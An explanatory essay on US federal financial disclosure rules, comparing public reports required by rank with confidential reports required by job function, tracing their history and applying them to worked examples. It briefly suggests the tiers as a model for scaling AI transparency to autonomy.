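# Financial disclosure tiers for public officials by rank and function, and their use as a model for AI transparency

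## What officials must disclose, to whom, and how the two tiers began

Public officials disclose their investments, outside income, debts and outside positions so that others can see where their private interests might overlap with their public work. The executive branch of the United States government has two tiers of filers, and the rest of its staff file nothing. Senior officials file reports that anyone may obtain. Less senior officials whose duties carry real discretion, such as over contracts or permits, file reports that stay inside their agency. An official's tier depends on grade and duties, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. AI transparency rules could follow the same model, with regulators asking more of an AI system the more it decides without human review.

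Suppose a career executive at the Treasury Department and a contracting officer at another agency each own $20,000 of stock in the same computer maker. The contracting officer writes the requests for proposals for a large purchase of computer equipment. The executive is a public filer, so she lists the company and a value range (more than $15,000, up to $50,000) on Form 278e of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), and a journalist or a rival bidder can get a copy. The contracting officer is a confidential filer. He lists the company without a value on OGE Form 450, which his agency may release to the public only under a federal court order or the terms of the Privacy Act.

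The difference comes from their positions. The executive ranks above the General Schedule, the federal pay scale for most civil servants, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. The contracting officer is on that scale but exercises judgment over a purchase with little supervision. The officer's holding is much more likely than the executive's to conflict with its owner's work, but the public cannot see it. The rules for both reports are in *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations.

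OGE writes those rules and supervises the agencies' ethics offices. The head of each agency names a designated agency ethics official, who runs the system there and reviews the reports personally or through a delegate. That official must also file a public report, regardless of grade. An agency needs OGE's written approval to ask its staff for more than the standard forms.

### The conflict-of-interest statute

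The criminal statute 18 U.S.C. 208 binds both employees. It bars an executive branch employee from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the employee knows he or she has a financial interest. Particular matters include contracts, applications, claims, charges and arrests. Participation covers recommending, advising and investigating as well as deciding, so an analyst who writes a recommendation can break the law along with the superior who signs it. The interests of a spouse, minor child or general partner count as the employee's own, as do those of an organization in which the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and those of anyone with whom the employee is negotiating about a future job. According to OGE's page *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an interest is disqualifying only if there is a close causal link between the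 government matter and the employee's finances. The Treasury executive's stock would probably not be a disqualifying interest if her office never buys or regulates computers.

The offense has no rank threshold, and nothing in the wording requires that the employee gained anything or decided badly. Knowing participation is enough.

The law allows exceptions. The official who appointed the employee may grant a waiver, but the employee must first describe the matter, disclose the interest in full and get a written finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his or her service. OGE may exempt whole classes of interests by regulation as too remote or inconsequential, as it has done for diversified mutual funds. For advisory committee members who are special government employees, meaning people appointed for temporary duties of at most 130 days in any 365, the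 appointing official may review the member's disclosure report and certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Agencies must give a copy of an individual waiver to anyone who asks, minus material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. This rule applies to both tiers, so a confidential filer who obtains a waiver may lose some privacy.

Section 208 requires employees to reveal an interest only when they seek a waiver. An agency relying on that alone would learn of most conflicts by chance or after the fact. Disclosure reports are meant to fill that gap. A new filer in either tier normally has 30 days after taking the post to submit one. The reviewer compares the listed holdings with the duties of the post and, where they overlap, can require an ethics agreement, in which the filer commits to sell the asset, resign the outside position or stay out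 of certain matters. In an example from OGE's rules, a new employee of a federal safety board owns stock in an airline. She agrees not to take part in investigations of accidents involving that airline's aircraft until she has sold the stock. She emails this commitment to the ethics official and asks her supervisor and subordinates to send her nothing that concerns the company.

The filing deadlines leave gaps. An employee can work for up to 30 days before anyone sees a report, although agencies may ask for it earlier and advisory committee members must file before they give any advice. Later purchases are a bigger problem in the lower tier. A public filer must report a stock trade within 45 days, while a confidential filer who buys stock in January need not report it until February 15 of the following year. Until then, preventing a conflict depends on the employee remembering section 208.

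The same aim of catching conflicts determines what goes into a report. According to the eCFR text, "financial disclosure reports are not net worth statements," and they collect only what the President, Congress or OGE has judged relevant to the ethics laws. Neither public nor confidential filers report the value of a family home or a federal pension. Public filers give the actual amount of outside earnings above $200 from any one source. Confidential filers name the source of earnings above $1,000 but not the amount, and they leave out bank accounts, Treasury bonds and diversified funds. In one OGE example, a confidential filer has a $200,000 mortgage, a car loan, a $15,000 credit card balance, a $2,500 debt to his mother-in-law and a $12,000 debt to his best friend. He reports only the debt to the friend, since ordinary lenders on ordinary terms have little influence over him. Reporting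 a prohibited asset does not make it lawful to keep.

### From confidential statements to public reports, 1965 to 1978

Congress prohibited some conflicts of interest before it required officials to report their finances. Senator Wayne Morse proposed in 1946 that senators file annual statements of income, and he later extended the idea to everyone the federal government paid more than $10,000 a year. President Truman backed this in principle in 1951, but Congress enacted neither proposal. When Congress rewrote the bribery and conflict-of-interest laws in 1962 and created the present section 208, it again left disclosure out.

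President Johnson's *Executive Order 11222* (1965) required agency heads, certain presidential appointees and full-time members of presidential commissions to send the chairman of the Civil Service Commission lists of the businesses and institutions they served or held interests in, their creditors, and their real estate other than their home. They had to update the lists every quarter. The chairman or an agency head could release the contents only "for good cause shown."

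Lower-ranking officials filed with their own agency heads. The Office of Government Ethics, in *Proposed Revisions to the Executive Branch Confidential Financial Disclosure Reporting Regulation* (2005), recounts that the first regulations covered certain employees at GS-16 and above, hearing examiners, and others whom agencies selected because they exercised judgment in making or recommending certain decisions. The rules therefore considered both grade and function from the start, though all the filings were confidential. The general minimum grade for ordinary staff was GS-13. Casselman (1974), in *Standards of Conduct*, a White House memorandum, put that minimum at $21,816 a year for the President's own staff and noted that special government employees had to file at any grade.

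The confidential system worked badly. In February 1977 the Comptroller General, head of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that many employees filed late or never, that agencies failed to spot and resolve many potential conflicts of interest, and that they had weak means of making an official stay out of a matter. He recommended a central ethics office. The problems were administrative, so making the disclosures public would not obviously have fixed them, and a better-run confidential system might have fixed most of them.

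The argument for public disclosure also came from the collapse of trust after Watergate. In *Public Officials Integrity Act of 1977* (1977), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs complained that no executive branch official had to file a public statement and that the President, the Vice President and the justices of the Supreme Court had to file nothing. It summarized five reasons witnesses gave for public disclosure. Disclosure would restore confidence in government. It would demonstrate the integrity of the great majority of officials, only a tiny fraction of whom had ever faced a charge of impropriety. It would deter conflicts of interest, because officials would know that outsiders could check. It would keep people whose finances could not stand scrutiny out of office, and it would let citizens judge officials' performance in light of their holdings. The 1977 committee called public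 disclosure "the first step toward a self-monitoring ethics system," a description quoted in a later committee report, *Ethics in Government Act of 1978 Amendment* (1983).

Most of these reasons depend on the public following an official's decisions. Voters and reporters can weigh a cabinet secretary's decisions against his stocks because they follow those decisions, but few of them follow a procurement clerk's. The committee accordingly wrote of "high-level" officials throughout its case for publicity, and most of its witnesses wanted the same rule for that level in all three branches. Its five reasons support drawing the line for public disclosure somewhere near the top of the civil service, but they don't establish which grade it should be.

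The *Ethics in Government Act* of 1978 (Public Law 95-521) required public reports from the President, the Vice President, everyone at GS-16 or above (the General Schedule then had grades above 15), everyone outside the schedule with equivalent basic pay, and military officers from grade O-7, the lowest rank of general or admiral. Administrative law judges had to file regardless of pay, as did political staff in confidential or policy-making jobs, unless the director of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) excluded them. The act also created OGE, at first inside the Civil Service Commission. The early reports were less precise than today's. They sorted property into six value bands, the highest of which began at $250,000.

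Congress changed little for officials below the threshold for public disclosure. The act let the President require confidential reports from them in any form he chose, and the system Johnson set up in 1965 continued. OGE's current rules keep these reports confidential to protect privacy, because they contain sensitive commercial and personal information about people the public has less reason to watch.

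### Joining the two systems, 1986 to 1992

For more than a decade, the public and confidential systems ran side by side under separate authorities, with different forms and rules. In *Financial Disclosure Provisions of the Ethics in Government Act* (1985), GAO told Congress that the Justice Department interpreted the act's disclosure requirements as applying only to the Senior Executive Service (the corps of top career managers) and grades 16 and above. GAO added that the President could extend them by executive order.

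President Reagan issued Executive Order 12565 the next year, rewriting the reporting part of Johnson's order. Under the amended text, which appears in the National Archives' *Executive Order 11222* (1965), confidential reporting was to "complement" the public system, OGE was to set criteria, and each agency was to designate the positions whose holders would file. OGE first proposed, in a draft of December 1986, that every agency write its own regulations under general standards. Commenters disliked the plan, largely because the result would have differed so much from the public system, and OGE dropped it.

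In April 1989 President Bush revoked the earlier orders and, in Executive Order 12674, told OGE to create a single confidential reporting system for the whole executive branch. In November Congress passed the Ethics Reform Act, which gave OGE its own statutory power to require confidential reports. The act also revised the exceptions to section 208 and gave OGE's director the power to exempt trivial interests.

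OGE issued the joint rules in April 1992, and they took effect that October. Filers now had to report on a twelve-month period, whereas the old statements had shown only what they owned on the day of filing. In a larger change, OGE dropped the general GS-13 minimum for filing and told agencies to decide whether the duties of each position at GS-15 or below required significant judgment in listed areas such as contracting. As a result, public filing came to depend mainly on grade, while confidential filing depended on job function.

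The two-tier design remains, but its details have changed. The threshold for public reports is now just above GS-15, as Justia's copy of the later statute shows. The disclosure sections moved to chapter 131 of title 5 in 2022, according to the current compilation of the U.S. Congress' *Ethics in Government Act of 1978* (1978). The contents of the two reports also diverged. After surveying ethics officials in 2003, the Office of Government Ethics proposed dropping items such as diversified funds and credit card debt from the confidential form because they helped reviewers too little to justify the burden on filers. The current rules omit both.

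### Two purposes, and a duty that belongs to the post

Section 2634.104 of the current rules gives each tier its own purpose. High-level officials disclose publicly "to ensure confidence in the integrity of the Federal Government." Less senior employees in designated positions disclose confidentially to help their agency review conflicts of interest. Agencies review the public reports for conflicts too. The confidential form can be shorter because it serves only the conflict review, and a reviewer who knows the filer's duties needs the name of the company and can ask about the rest.

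In both tiers, the duty to file depends on the post's grade or pay, its powers, and how closely it is supervised. Everyone who holds the post must file, whereas a duty based on suspicion would apply only to the individual linked to, for example, a complaint or an unexplained payment.

In one of OGE's examples, a GS-15 employee fills a senior executive's post from October 15 to December 31. He must file a public report because he has done that job for more than 60 days, even if his holdings and honesty have not changed. An employee who objects to filing a confidential report may complain to the agency head. The agency head reviews whether the position should require a report, so a clean record does not exempt the employee.

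The 1977 committee's second reason, showing that most officials are honest, depends on this approach because it requires reports from people whom nobody suspects. But the approach makes many officials hand over private information in which a reviewer finds nothing wrong, and some have taken that objection to court. It can also miss an employee whose post falls in neither tier but who owns stock that conflicts with her work. Section 208 applies to her in full, but no reviewer will have a report that shows the stock.

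## Senior executives: public reports required by rank

Most public filers are in the public tier because of their rank. The eCFR's *Public filer defined*, which lists the covered positions as of August 2026, starts with the President and the Vice President. Its main class covers everyone in a job above GS-15, including career members of the Senior Executive Service. The STOCK Act of 2012 required public filers to report securities trades during the year. According to Federal News Network, Congress meant the act to cover some 28,000 senior federal employees. The executive branch has about two million civilian employees, so the public tier holds between 1 and 2 percent of them. The act would also have put these senior employees' financial information in a searchable online database, but Congress repealed that requirement in 2013 after the National Academy of Public Administration and the Senior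 Executives Association objected.

### The classes of public filers

The main class also includes jobs outside the General Schedule whose basic pay is at least 120 percent of the lowest GS-15 rate, and members of the uniformed services at grade O-7 or above. OGE's director can add any other position he or she finds to be "of equal classification."

All of these tests measure seniority rather than what the job involves. An Army colonel (O-6) can manage a weapons program worth billions without being in the public tier, which does include a brigadier general (O-7) with a small training command. The director can add equivalent positions to cover jobs in pay systems that have no grades to compare. Without that power, an agency could in theory remove its managers from the public tier by changing their titles and shifting part of their pay into allowances.

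Other officials file publicly because of the office they hold. Administrative law judges file at any level of pay. They decide disputes between agencies and the people or companies that the agencies regulate or pay, and a party to such a dispute has good reason to want to know what the judge owns. OGE's director and the agencies' ethics officials, who review other officials' holdings, also file publicly. Civilians in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, file if they hold a commission of appointment from the President, but this rule excludes special government employees. At the Postal Service, the Postmaster General, the deputy and the governors file because of their positions, and other staff file if their basic pay reaches the 120 percent line.

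Some people must file a report before they hold any office. According to the eCFR, a civilian nominee who needs Senate confirmation must file within five days after the President sends the nomination to the Senate, and may file as soon as the President announces the choice. A candidate for President must file within 30 days of becoming a candidate or by May 15 of that year, whichever is later, but no later than 30 days before the election.

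### The pay line outside the General Schedule

Several agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, have their own pay scales, so "above GS-15" has no direct meaning there. The 120 percent test uses a pay threshold instead. In 2025 the lowest GS-15 rate was $125,133, and 120 percent of that was about $150,160. The threshold changes whenever the General Schedule does, and the Office of Government Ethics issued an advisory with the new thresholds on January 20, 2026. Basic pay rose by 1 percent that month, raising the lowest GS-15 rate to about $126,384 and the threshold to about $151,660.

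Federal pay law uses the same 120 percent multiplier to set minimum pay for senior executives, so an employee outside the schedule must file publicly if the job pays at least that minimum.

Many GS-15 employees earn more than that threshold but do not file publicly, because the pay test applies only to jobs outside the General Schedule. For jobs on the schedule, only the grade counts, and public reports are required only above GS-15. A new GS-15 in the Washington area earned about $167,600 in 2025, well over the threshold, but that included a locality supplement of about 34 percent. Most federal salaries include such a supplement, and it is not part of basic pay. Basic pay alone can also exceed the threshold, because the top step of GS-15 pays about 30 percent more than the bottom step, or roughly $162,700 in 2025.

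Two government lawyers with the same duties can therefore be in different tiers. One is at the top of GS-15 and does not file publicly, while the other works for an agency with its own pay scale, has basic pay of $155,000, and files publicly. The difference is hard to defend as a judgment about either lawyer's power. The pay rule's main advantage is that it takes almost no work to apply, since a personnel office can sort thousands of employees from payroll records without reading job descriptions.

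Pay bands complicate the test. Some agencies have merged several grades into one broad band, which may start below the threshold for public filing and end above it. The rule refers to the rate at which an agency fixes the pay of a position, which in such a band could mean the bottom of the band or the employee's salary. On the first reading, nobody in the band files publicly, and on the second, a raise could make an employee a public filer with no change in duties. The director's power over positions "of equal classification" offers a solution because it lets OGE compare the job itself with jobs above GS-15.

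### Political appointees below the senior ranks

For one group, the duty to file publicly depends on function rather than rank. An employee below the senior ranks must file publicly if the position is outside the competitive civil service because of its "confidential or policy-making character." Most of these employees are Schedule C political appointees, including special assistants, speechwriters and confidential secretaries. A GS-11 aide can therefore be required to file publicly even when a career GS-15 manager in the same office is not.

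This class would otherwise include many people with little influence, so OGE's director may exclude individuals or groups if this would not harm the government's integrity or public confidence in it. The rules contain two versions of this test, and the stricter one applies to higher grades.

The agency's own ethics official can make the exclusion in writing if the position pays no more than GS-13, or has comparable pay and responsibilities outside the schedule, and its holder has no "substantial" policy-making role. For GS-14 and GS-15 positions, the agency must apply to OGE, which decides case by case, and show that the employee has no policy-making role at all. The exclusion takes effect when the agency sends OGE the employee's name and a description of the position, but OGE can later find it improper and set a deadline for the missing report. In both cases, the ethics official must then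 consider whether the employee should file a confidential report.

An example in the rules shows how strict the second test is. An agency asks OGE to exclude a Schedule C special assistant at GS-14 who analyzes policy options and presents findings and recommendations to superiors. OGE refuses because advice that shapes a decision counts as a policy-making role, even if the assistant makes no decisions. Recommending similarly counts as participation under the conflict-of-interest statute. At GS-13, the same assistant might have obtained an exclusion if the ethics official judged the role less than substantial.

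The correction applies only to this group. A career GS-15 does not become a public filer by writing most of a major regulation. A highly paid specialist outside the General Schedule cannot use these exclusions to leave the public tier, even if he shows that he has no say in policy, because they cover only people who file because they hold a confidential or policy-making position. Congress evidently considered rank a reliable sign of influence for top officials but not for political staff, whose influence may come from their closeness to a cabinet secretary.

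### Acting officials and the 60-day rule

The 60-day rule that requires acting executives to file public reports applies to everyone in a covered job, and it counts days within a single calendar year. An agency's ethics official estimates at the outset whether a new arrival will serve more than 60 days, and OGE's director does so for nominees. Someone who is unlikely to serve more than 60 days need not file a public report on entering or leaving, though a special government employee in that situation files a confidential report instead.

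If the estimate turns out too low, the official has 15 calendar days after the sixtieth day of duty to file. The GS-15 employee in OGE's example, who fills in from October 15 to December 31, is in the post for 78 days. His sixtieth day is December 13, so if his agency had expected a shorter stay, his first report would be due on December 28. He also owes an annual report the following May.

The count restarts on January 1, so timing matters more than it should. An employee who acts in an executive's place from November 2, 2026, to March 1, 2027, serves 120 days in a row but only 60 in each year. He never owes a public report, though he has held the post far longer than the employee who started in October. Nothing suggests that agencies plan absences around this. Any bright-line threshold leaves gaps of this kind, but counting days over a rolling 12 months would close this one.

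### Schedule Policy/Career

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) created a category of civil service jobs that seemed likely to enlarge the public tier greatly. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes it as covering career positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" that do not normally change hands when a new President arrives. A 2020 executive order had created a similar category, Schedule F, which President Biden abolished the next year. The new rule removes these employees' right to appeal a dismissal. The Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) gives an estimate that 50,000 people would be affected and notes that the President would choose the positions.

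The ethics statute uses nearly the same words. It requires public reports from anyone in a position outside the competitive service "by reason of being of a confidential or policymaking character." The Office of Government Ethics' *Guidance on Financial Disclosure Filing Extensions for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026) accepted that career employees who moved into the new schedule would therefore ordinarily become public filers on the day of the move. They would have to file an entry report within 30 days and report their trades from then on. If all 50,000 had been new to the public tier, it would have nearly tripled.

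OGE chose to exclude employees in the new schedule from public filing as a group, using the same power that lets it exclude individual political appointees. Until the exclusion was ready, it advised agencies to give these employees a 45-day extension, except those who already filed publicly on other grounds. OGE had earlier taken the view that a filer with an extension does not have to file if the duty to do so ends before the extension does. An employee who entered the schedule on June 3, 2026, when the President issued an executive order on it, would have had an entry report due on July 3, or August 17 with the extension.

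The exclusion came in time. The Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities* page shows that OGE sent its draft to the White House budget office on March 17 and published the regulation on July 23, with comments due by August 24. OGE issued it as an interim final regulation, which agencies use to put a rule into effect before hearing from the public. Employees in Schedule Policy/Career therefore keep the filing status their positions had before the move, and those who were not public filers do not become public filers because of it.

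The Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives two reasons for the exclusion: it should not harm the government's integrity or public confidence in it, and public reports would unnecessarily burden these employees and the ethics staff. These reasons have some force for employees who did not have to file publicly before, because moving their jobs to a new schedule changes how easily the government can fire them but not their duties, investments or power over policy.

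But it is hard to reconcile with the refusal of the GS-14 special assistant. A career GS-14 analyst who studies policy options and makes recommendations to superiors does the same work as that assistant. The government now calls the analyst's position "policy-influencing" when it decides how easily it can fire her, yet only the assistant must file a public report. The difference is that the assistant is a political appointee. That may be a good reason to treat them differently, since political staff arrive with an administration and often come from the industries or campaigns around it. But the statute's wording concerns the character of the position rather than how its holder was hired.

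### One executive's reports, from entry to departure

The Treasury executive with $20,000 of stock in a computer maker will file several kinds of report over her career. If she moves up from GS-15 to the Senior Executive Service on February 1, 2027, her entry report is due within 30 days, by March 3. She files it on the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report*. The form's instructions require every filer to complete the parts on outside positions, employment income and agreements, a spouse's employment, other assets, and debts. New entrants and nominees also complete a part on their earlier sources of pay.

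She must file an annual report for 2027 by May 15, 2028. If she had started on November 15, 2027, she would not have had to file one, because she would have served only 47 days that year.

In the meantime, she sells the computer stock on June 10, 2027, and receives her broker's statement on July 5. She must file a transaction report within 30 days of learning of the trade and within 45 days of the trade itself. The first deadline is August 4 and the second is July 25, so she must file by July 25. She need not list the sale again in her annual report if she has already disclosed it in full. The annual report also covers sales of real estate other than a personal residence. She must report the sale of a beach house that she rented out for one month every summer, but not the sale of a house that she only lived in.

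If she moves to a senior post at the Commerce Department within 30 days of leaving the Treasury, she files neither a termination report nor a new entry report. Commerce should ask the Treasury for her last report and check it against her new duties, because stock that posed no conflict of interest at the Treasury may pose one at Commerce. If she leaves government on March 7, 2029, her termination report is due by April 6, and she owes no annual report that May. She may file up to 15 days before she leaves, provided she updates the report if anything changes.

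The reviewing official may extend each deadline by up to 45 days for good cause, and then by another 45 if the filer gives specific reasons in writing. With both extensions, a report due on May 15 may arrive as late as August 13, more than seven months after the end of the year it covers. The President's annual report for 2025 had one extension. According to the reviewer's notes in the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), the office received the 847-page document on June 29, 2026, the last day the extension allowed.

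### Review and public access

The statute gives the agency 60 days to review a report. OGE does a second review for Senate-confirmed appointees. After dealing with any conflicts, the reviewer signs a certification that the filer complies with the law, based on "information contained in this report." Reviewers do not normally check the report against bank or brokerage records, so they may well miss an account that the filer left out.

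Making the reports public lets people other than the reviewer read them, and those people may know things the reviewer does not. Anyone may request a senior executive's report from the agency, which must normally release it within 30 days of receiving it from the filer. The requester must give a name, occupation and address in writing, and the request is also public, so the executive can find out who made it. The statute forbids using a report for a credit rating, to solicit money, or for commercial purposes other than news reporting. Agencies destroy the reports after six years unless they are still needed for an investigation.

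Reports from the most prominent officials are easier to get. The Office of Government Ethics has a searchable online collection of reports that also contains ethics agreements, certificates of divestiture and conflict-of-interest waivers. Readers can sometimes use it to trace a holding from the original disclosure to the promise to sell and the proof of sale. They usually still have to request a Treasury career executive's report in writing, so they must already have a reason to look for it.

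Much of that curiosity comes from journalists, who concentrate on the White House. In *Trump gave White House aides tens of thousands in cash gifts*, Miller (2026) reported from newly released disclosures that the President had personally given money to close aides on top of their government salaries. An ethics official could have learned of the gifts from a confidential report, but the public would not have. The case fits the Senate committee's 1977 argument for public reports, though reporters were already watching the people involved.

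### Late fees and other penalties

A public filer who is more than 30 days late must pay $200, and the fee can be waived only in extraordinary circumstances. If the filer has an extension, the 30 days start when it ends. Even without an extension, a stock trade can therefore stay out of public view for 75 days before the filer owes anything.

The best-documented recent cases involve the President. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire Trump Blows Deadline to Disclose Stock Trades Worth Millions* reports on a *Washington Post* analysis of forms that OGE released in May 2026. The *Post* found that he had paid $200 for late transaction reports in August 2025 and another $200 in March 2026, and that his disclosures for early 2026 covered at least $220 million in transactions. The *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) from BEGA, Washington, D.C.'s ethics board, adds that the charge applied to each late report,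 regardless of how many trades it contained. The reviewer's notes on his annual report mention further late fees for trades he had not previously reported.

One of the released forms shows why a delay can matter. The Office of Government Ethics' *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026), digitally signed on May 13, lists purchases of Procter & Gamble and Texas Instruments stock on January 12 and of Nvidia stock on February 10, each worth between $1 million and $5 million. The January purchases were due to be reported by February 26 and the Nvidia purchase by March 27. The Daily Beast notes that Nvidia announced a major deal with Meta days after the President's purchase, and its shares rose by about 2.5 percent. The public saw the purchase in mid-May, about seven weeks after the deadline. The Trump Organization stated that neither the President nor his family has any role in choosing specific investments,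 and the timing alone does not prove otherwise. With prompt reports, people could have asked about the President's role while the deal was still news.

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the President, so no ethics official can use his report to keep him out of a matter. His disclosures have to work through publicity, which loses much of its value when it comes late. A late report from the Treasury executive does less damage, because the statute still applies to her in the meantime.

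A $200 fee cannot deter anyone with millions of dollars in trades, and it does not rise with the sums involved or the number of earlier offenses. Small flat penalties also exist outside the federal government. BEGA fined a member of the D.C. Council $300 for each of three reports that he never filed, $900 in all. It also censured him publicly, saying that his failure to file undermined the public's trust, and the censure may well have been the heavier penalty for an elected official.

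Deliberate violations carry stronger penalties under federal law. If a filer knowingly and willfully falsifies a report or fails to file one, the Attorney General may sue for a civil penalty. Congress set the maximum at $50,000, and it has since risen with inflation. Willful violations can also be crimes, and a filer who falsifies a report may go to prison for up to a year. Both routes require proof of intent, and a busy official with a careless broker can usually offer an innocent explanation. Short of that, an agency head may discipline an employee who files late or not at all. That threat is serious for a career executive, whose superiors control her assignments and bonus, but it doesn't apply to the President, who has no superior.

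## Contracting officers and inspectors: confidential reports required by duties

Most federal employees who disclose their finances file confidential reports, which are required because of the decisions their jobs allow them to make. Agencies required 407,912 confidential reports in 2025, about twelve times the 33,301 public ones, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. The totals come from 139 of 142 agencies, and the office does not verify them. Special government employees had to file 26,660 of the confidential reports. Regular employees had to file the other 381,252, or roughly one report for every five civilians in the executive branch, although some of the filers are military officers.

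An agency can identify most public filers from payroll records, but it has to look at what each job involves to identify confidential filers. One employee can therefore be required to file a confidential report while another at the same grade is not.

### The function test

The test is in section 2634.904 of OGE's rules, which the eCFR reproduces. An agency can work through it as six questions about a position:

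1. Is it at GS-15 or below, at military grade O-6 or below, or under the pay line for jobs outside the General Schedule?
2. Do its duties require the employee to participate personally and substantially in a government action, either by deciding or by exercising significant judgment?
3. Does the employee do so "without substantial supervision and review"?
4. Does the action concern contracting or procurement; grants, subsidies, licenses or other federal benefits; the regulation or auditing of an outside party; or some other decision with a direct and substantial economic effect on an outside party?
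5. If the position does not qualify on those grounds, do its duties still call for a report, either to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest or to carry out the purpose of a law that the employee administers or must follow?
6. Do the duties make a conflict of interest so unlikely that the agency head can exclude the position?

An employee below the public tier must therefore file if he or she exercises largely unsupervised judgment in one of the listed areas. The catch-all clause in the fifth question is a separate ground for filing and has no supervision requirement, so an agency can use it to collect reports from staff whose superiors check everything they do.

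The catch-all clause has also become broader. In 2006 it covered employees who needed to file to avoid a conflict of interest "and" to carry out the purposes of a law. The current text has "or," so either reason is enough. Since nearly every federal job carries out some law, the clause is limited mainly by the agency's restraint.

"Personally and substantially" means the same here as in section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, but the function test covers fewer people than the statute does, so a closely supervised adviser can violate section 208 without having to file a report.

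OGE's rules do not define how much supervision is "substantial," so agencies have to interpret the term themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) applies the test to employees who act "without regular personal involvement of the supervisor." Its managers consider whether a supervisor accepts the employee's decisions with little or no review, according to NIH's *OGE 450 Filing Criteria*. Because the test depends on what happens in practice, an employee whose supervisor used to read every file but begins signing them unread should become a filer, even if the employee's title, grade and written duties have not changed. An AI agent's autonomy also depends on how much of its work a human reviews, so the same question would matter there.

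### The test applied to six jobs

In one example from OGE's rules, a contracting officer who writes the requests for proposals for computer equipment meets all the main conditions of the test. He works with "substantial independence of action" and uses significant judgment. He must file even if someone else chooses the winning bid, because his requests help determine what the government buys and which companies can compete.

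An environmental engineer inspects a factory to see whether the waste it releases into a stream stays within its permit limits. If the waste exceeds those limits, he can make the factory stop the release until it complies. The violation may also lead to civil penalties for the factory and criminal penalties for its managers. The engineer files a confidential financial disclosure report because he has wide discretion and his decisions can cost the factory a lot of money.

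A GS-13 employee at a grant-making agency reads applications from nonprofit organizations and advises a deputy assistant chairman on their merits. The work takes significant judgment, but the deputy assistant chairman and the assistant chairman both review the employee's analysis before the chairman decides who gets a grant. The employee therefore does not have to file a confidential report unless the agency uses the catch-all clause.

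This result is harder to defend than the others. Section 208 applies to the grant reviewer because he gives advice, and it treats the interests of any nonprofit on whose board he sits as his own. If he recommends a grant to that nonprofit, his superiors can judge whether his analysis is sound, but they have no report that lists his board seat. A well-argued recommendation may look the same whether or not its writer has an interest in it. On the other hand, a biased recommendation has to get past three people before it costs the government anything, and collecting reports from every junior analyst would be expensive.

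OGE took a different view of the GS-14 special assistant, who had to file publicly because she made recommendations to her superiors. Review by superiors can therefore exempt a career employee from confidential filing, but it did not exempt her, a political appointee, from public filing.

In one OGE example, a senior criminal investigator often leads felony investigations with substantial independence and usually decides what goes into the agency's report. OGE concludes that he should file a confidential report. Criminal investigation does not fit easily into any of the four listed subjects, but the catch-all clause mentions investigating and prosecuting violations of law as duties that might call for a report. GAO's *Federal Financial Disclosure Program* (2024) lists these duties alongside contracting, grants and regulation.

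A GS-5 procurement assistant types and files contract documents, answers questions about their status, and maintains a contract database. The agency can exclude her from filing a confidential report because she makes no decisions about contracts, which leaves only a remote possibility of a conflict of interest. A temporary draftsman whose drawings the agency uses to invite bids for a bridge is exempt for the same reason. Both seem to fall outside the main test, since neither exercises significant judgment over a contract. The examples are therefore of little help to an agency with the harder case of an employee who meets the test but is unlikely to have a conflict.

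### How the supervision criterion entered the definition

Before 2007, supervision was a reason to excuse an employee from filing rather than part of the definition of a filer. The Code of Federal Regulations then let an agency head exclude a position if its level of responsibility was so low that a report was unnecessary. The reason could be "the substantial degree of supervision and review over the position" or the inconsequential effect that any conflict would have on the government's integrity.

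In 2005 OGE proposed moving the supervision language into the definition, explaining that most agencies already read the definition and the exclusions together when deciding who should file. Thirteen agencies and one federal employee commented on the full set of changes, and five comments supported this one. OGE adopted it in *Revisions to the Executive Branch Confidential Financial Disclosure Reporting Regulation* (2006), which took effect on January 1, 2007.

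The change, which OGE presented as a clarification, also altered the default. Previously, an employee who exercised significant judgment over grants was a filer until the agency head excluded the position. Now the employee is a filer only if the agency first concludes that nobody closely supervises the work. The old exclusion also required a low level of responsibility, but close supervision alone is now enough to keep a fairly responsible employee outside the main test. OGE added the grant reviewer example in the same set of changes, yet GAO's 2024 report still describes the reviewer as someone an agency may exclude, which is closer to the old rule.

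One agency wanted to keep the exclusion for conflicts with inconsequential effects. OGE refused because it could hardly imagine the new definition covering an employee with very little responsibility. If it did, the agency could still use the exclusion for remote conflicts.

Another agency suggested requiring every agency to publish the titles of its filing positions and its criteria for selecting them. OGE rejected this as too burdensome for ethics officials and said it had "not identified any policy reason" for making these decisions public.

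The burden was probably real at large departments, though an agency that sends filing notices every year must already have some kind of list. The second reason is weaker, because confidentiality protects the filer's holdings and a list of job titles would not disclose them. Without a published list, outsiders can see how many reports an agency requires but not which jobs it has overlooked. Publication would let contractors, reporters and congressional staff notice that an agency had left out, say, the engineers who approve its largest projects.

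### One portfolio on both forms

Suppose the Treasury executive and the contracting officer have identical finances. Each owns $40,000 of stock in one company, $90,000 in a diversified mutual fund and $20,000 in a bank account, and each owes a friend $12,000. The executive lists all four items on Form 278e, while the contracting officer lists only the stock and the debt on Form 450.

| Item | Public report (Form 278e) | Confidential report (Form 450) |
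|---|---|---|
| $40,000 of one company's stock | Company, value of $15,001 to $50,000, type and amount of income | Company |
| $90,000 diversified fund | Fund, value of $50,001 to $100,000, income | Nothing |
| $20,000 bank account | Bank, value of $15,001 to $50,000, interest | Nothing |
| $12,000 loan from a friend | Friend, amount of $10,001 to $15,000 | Friend's name and location |

Anyone who reads the executive's report can work out that she has between about $80,000 and $200,000 in these three assets. The contracting officer's reviewer learns only that he owns stock in a named company and owes a named friend more than $10,000. GAO also notes that only public filers must specify whether a security belongs to them, their spouse or a minor child, or is held jointly. Confidential filers must include their families' assets but not say which family member owns them.

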